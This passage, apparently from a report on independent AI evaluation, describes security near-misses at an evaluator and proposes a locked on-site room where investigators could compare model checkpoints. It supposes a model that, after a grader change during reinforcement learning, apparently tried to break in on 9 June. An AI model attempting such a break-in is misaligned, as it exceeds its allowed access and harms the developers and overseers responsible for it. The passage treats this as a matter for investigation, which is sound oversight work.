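The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take confidential information to rivals. The companies' own engineers also move to rivals, so a few evaluators probably don't add much to that risk. Intruders are a more serious concern, because a small non-profit that holds several AI companies' secrets is an attractive target.

METR (2026) has described two near-misses of its own. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in the app disabled the login check, and an attacker asked one of the agents for its access key to an AI company's public models, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its tests often use large amounts of computing. The credits were also free, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on the key.

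In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website, and that database contained some sensitive model outputs that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

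METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. But it was partly lucky in May, because it took the faulty service offline during the attack and then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and added spending alerts to access keys where possible.

According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff use codenames for unreleased models in ordinary conversation, even when everyone present knows which model they mean. They also keep a log of slips and near-misses. A developer choosing an evaluator should ask to see such a log, because an organisation with no slips on record is probably not looking for them.

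Neither of METR's flaws could have exposed transcripts that never left a developer's building. This is a strong argument for on-site access, as long as investigators can return to check their facts before publishing.

To help investigators examine the break-in of 9 June, the example developer could set up a locked room with two machines. One would hold every transcript since reinforcement learning began on 30 May, with an AI model to search them. The other, a server with eight chips and no network connection, would hold two saved training states, one from 14:00 on 9 June and one from just before the grader changed. Investigators could then give both versions of the model the same task and see whether only the later one tried to break in.

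The developer would check the investigators' notes before they left the room and list anything it held back. At the $55 an hour used earlier, keeping the eight-chip server available for a month would cost about $40,000, so the developer could afford to leave the room open until the report came out.
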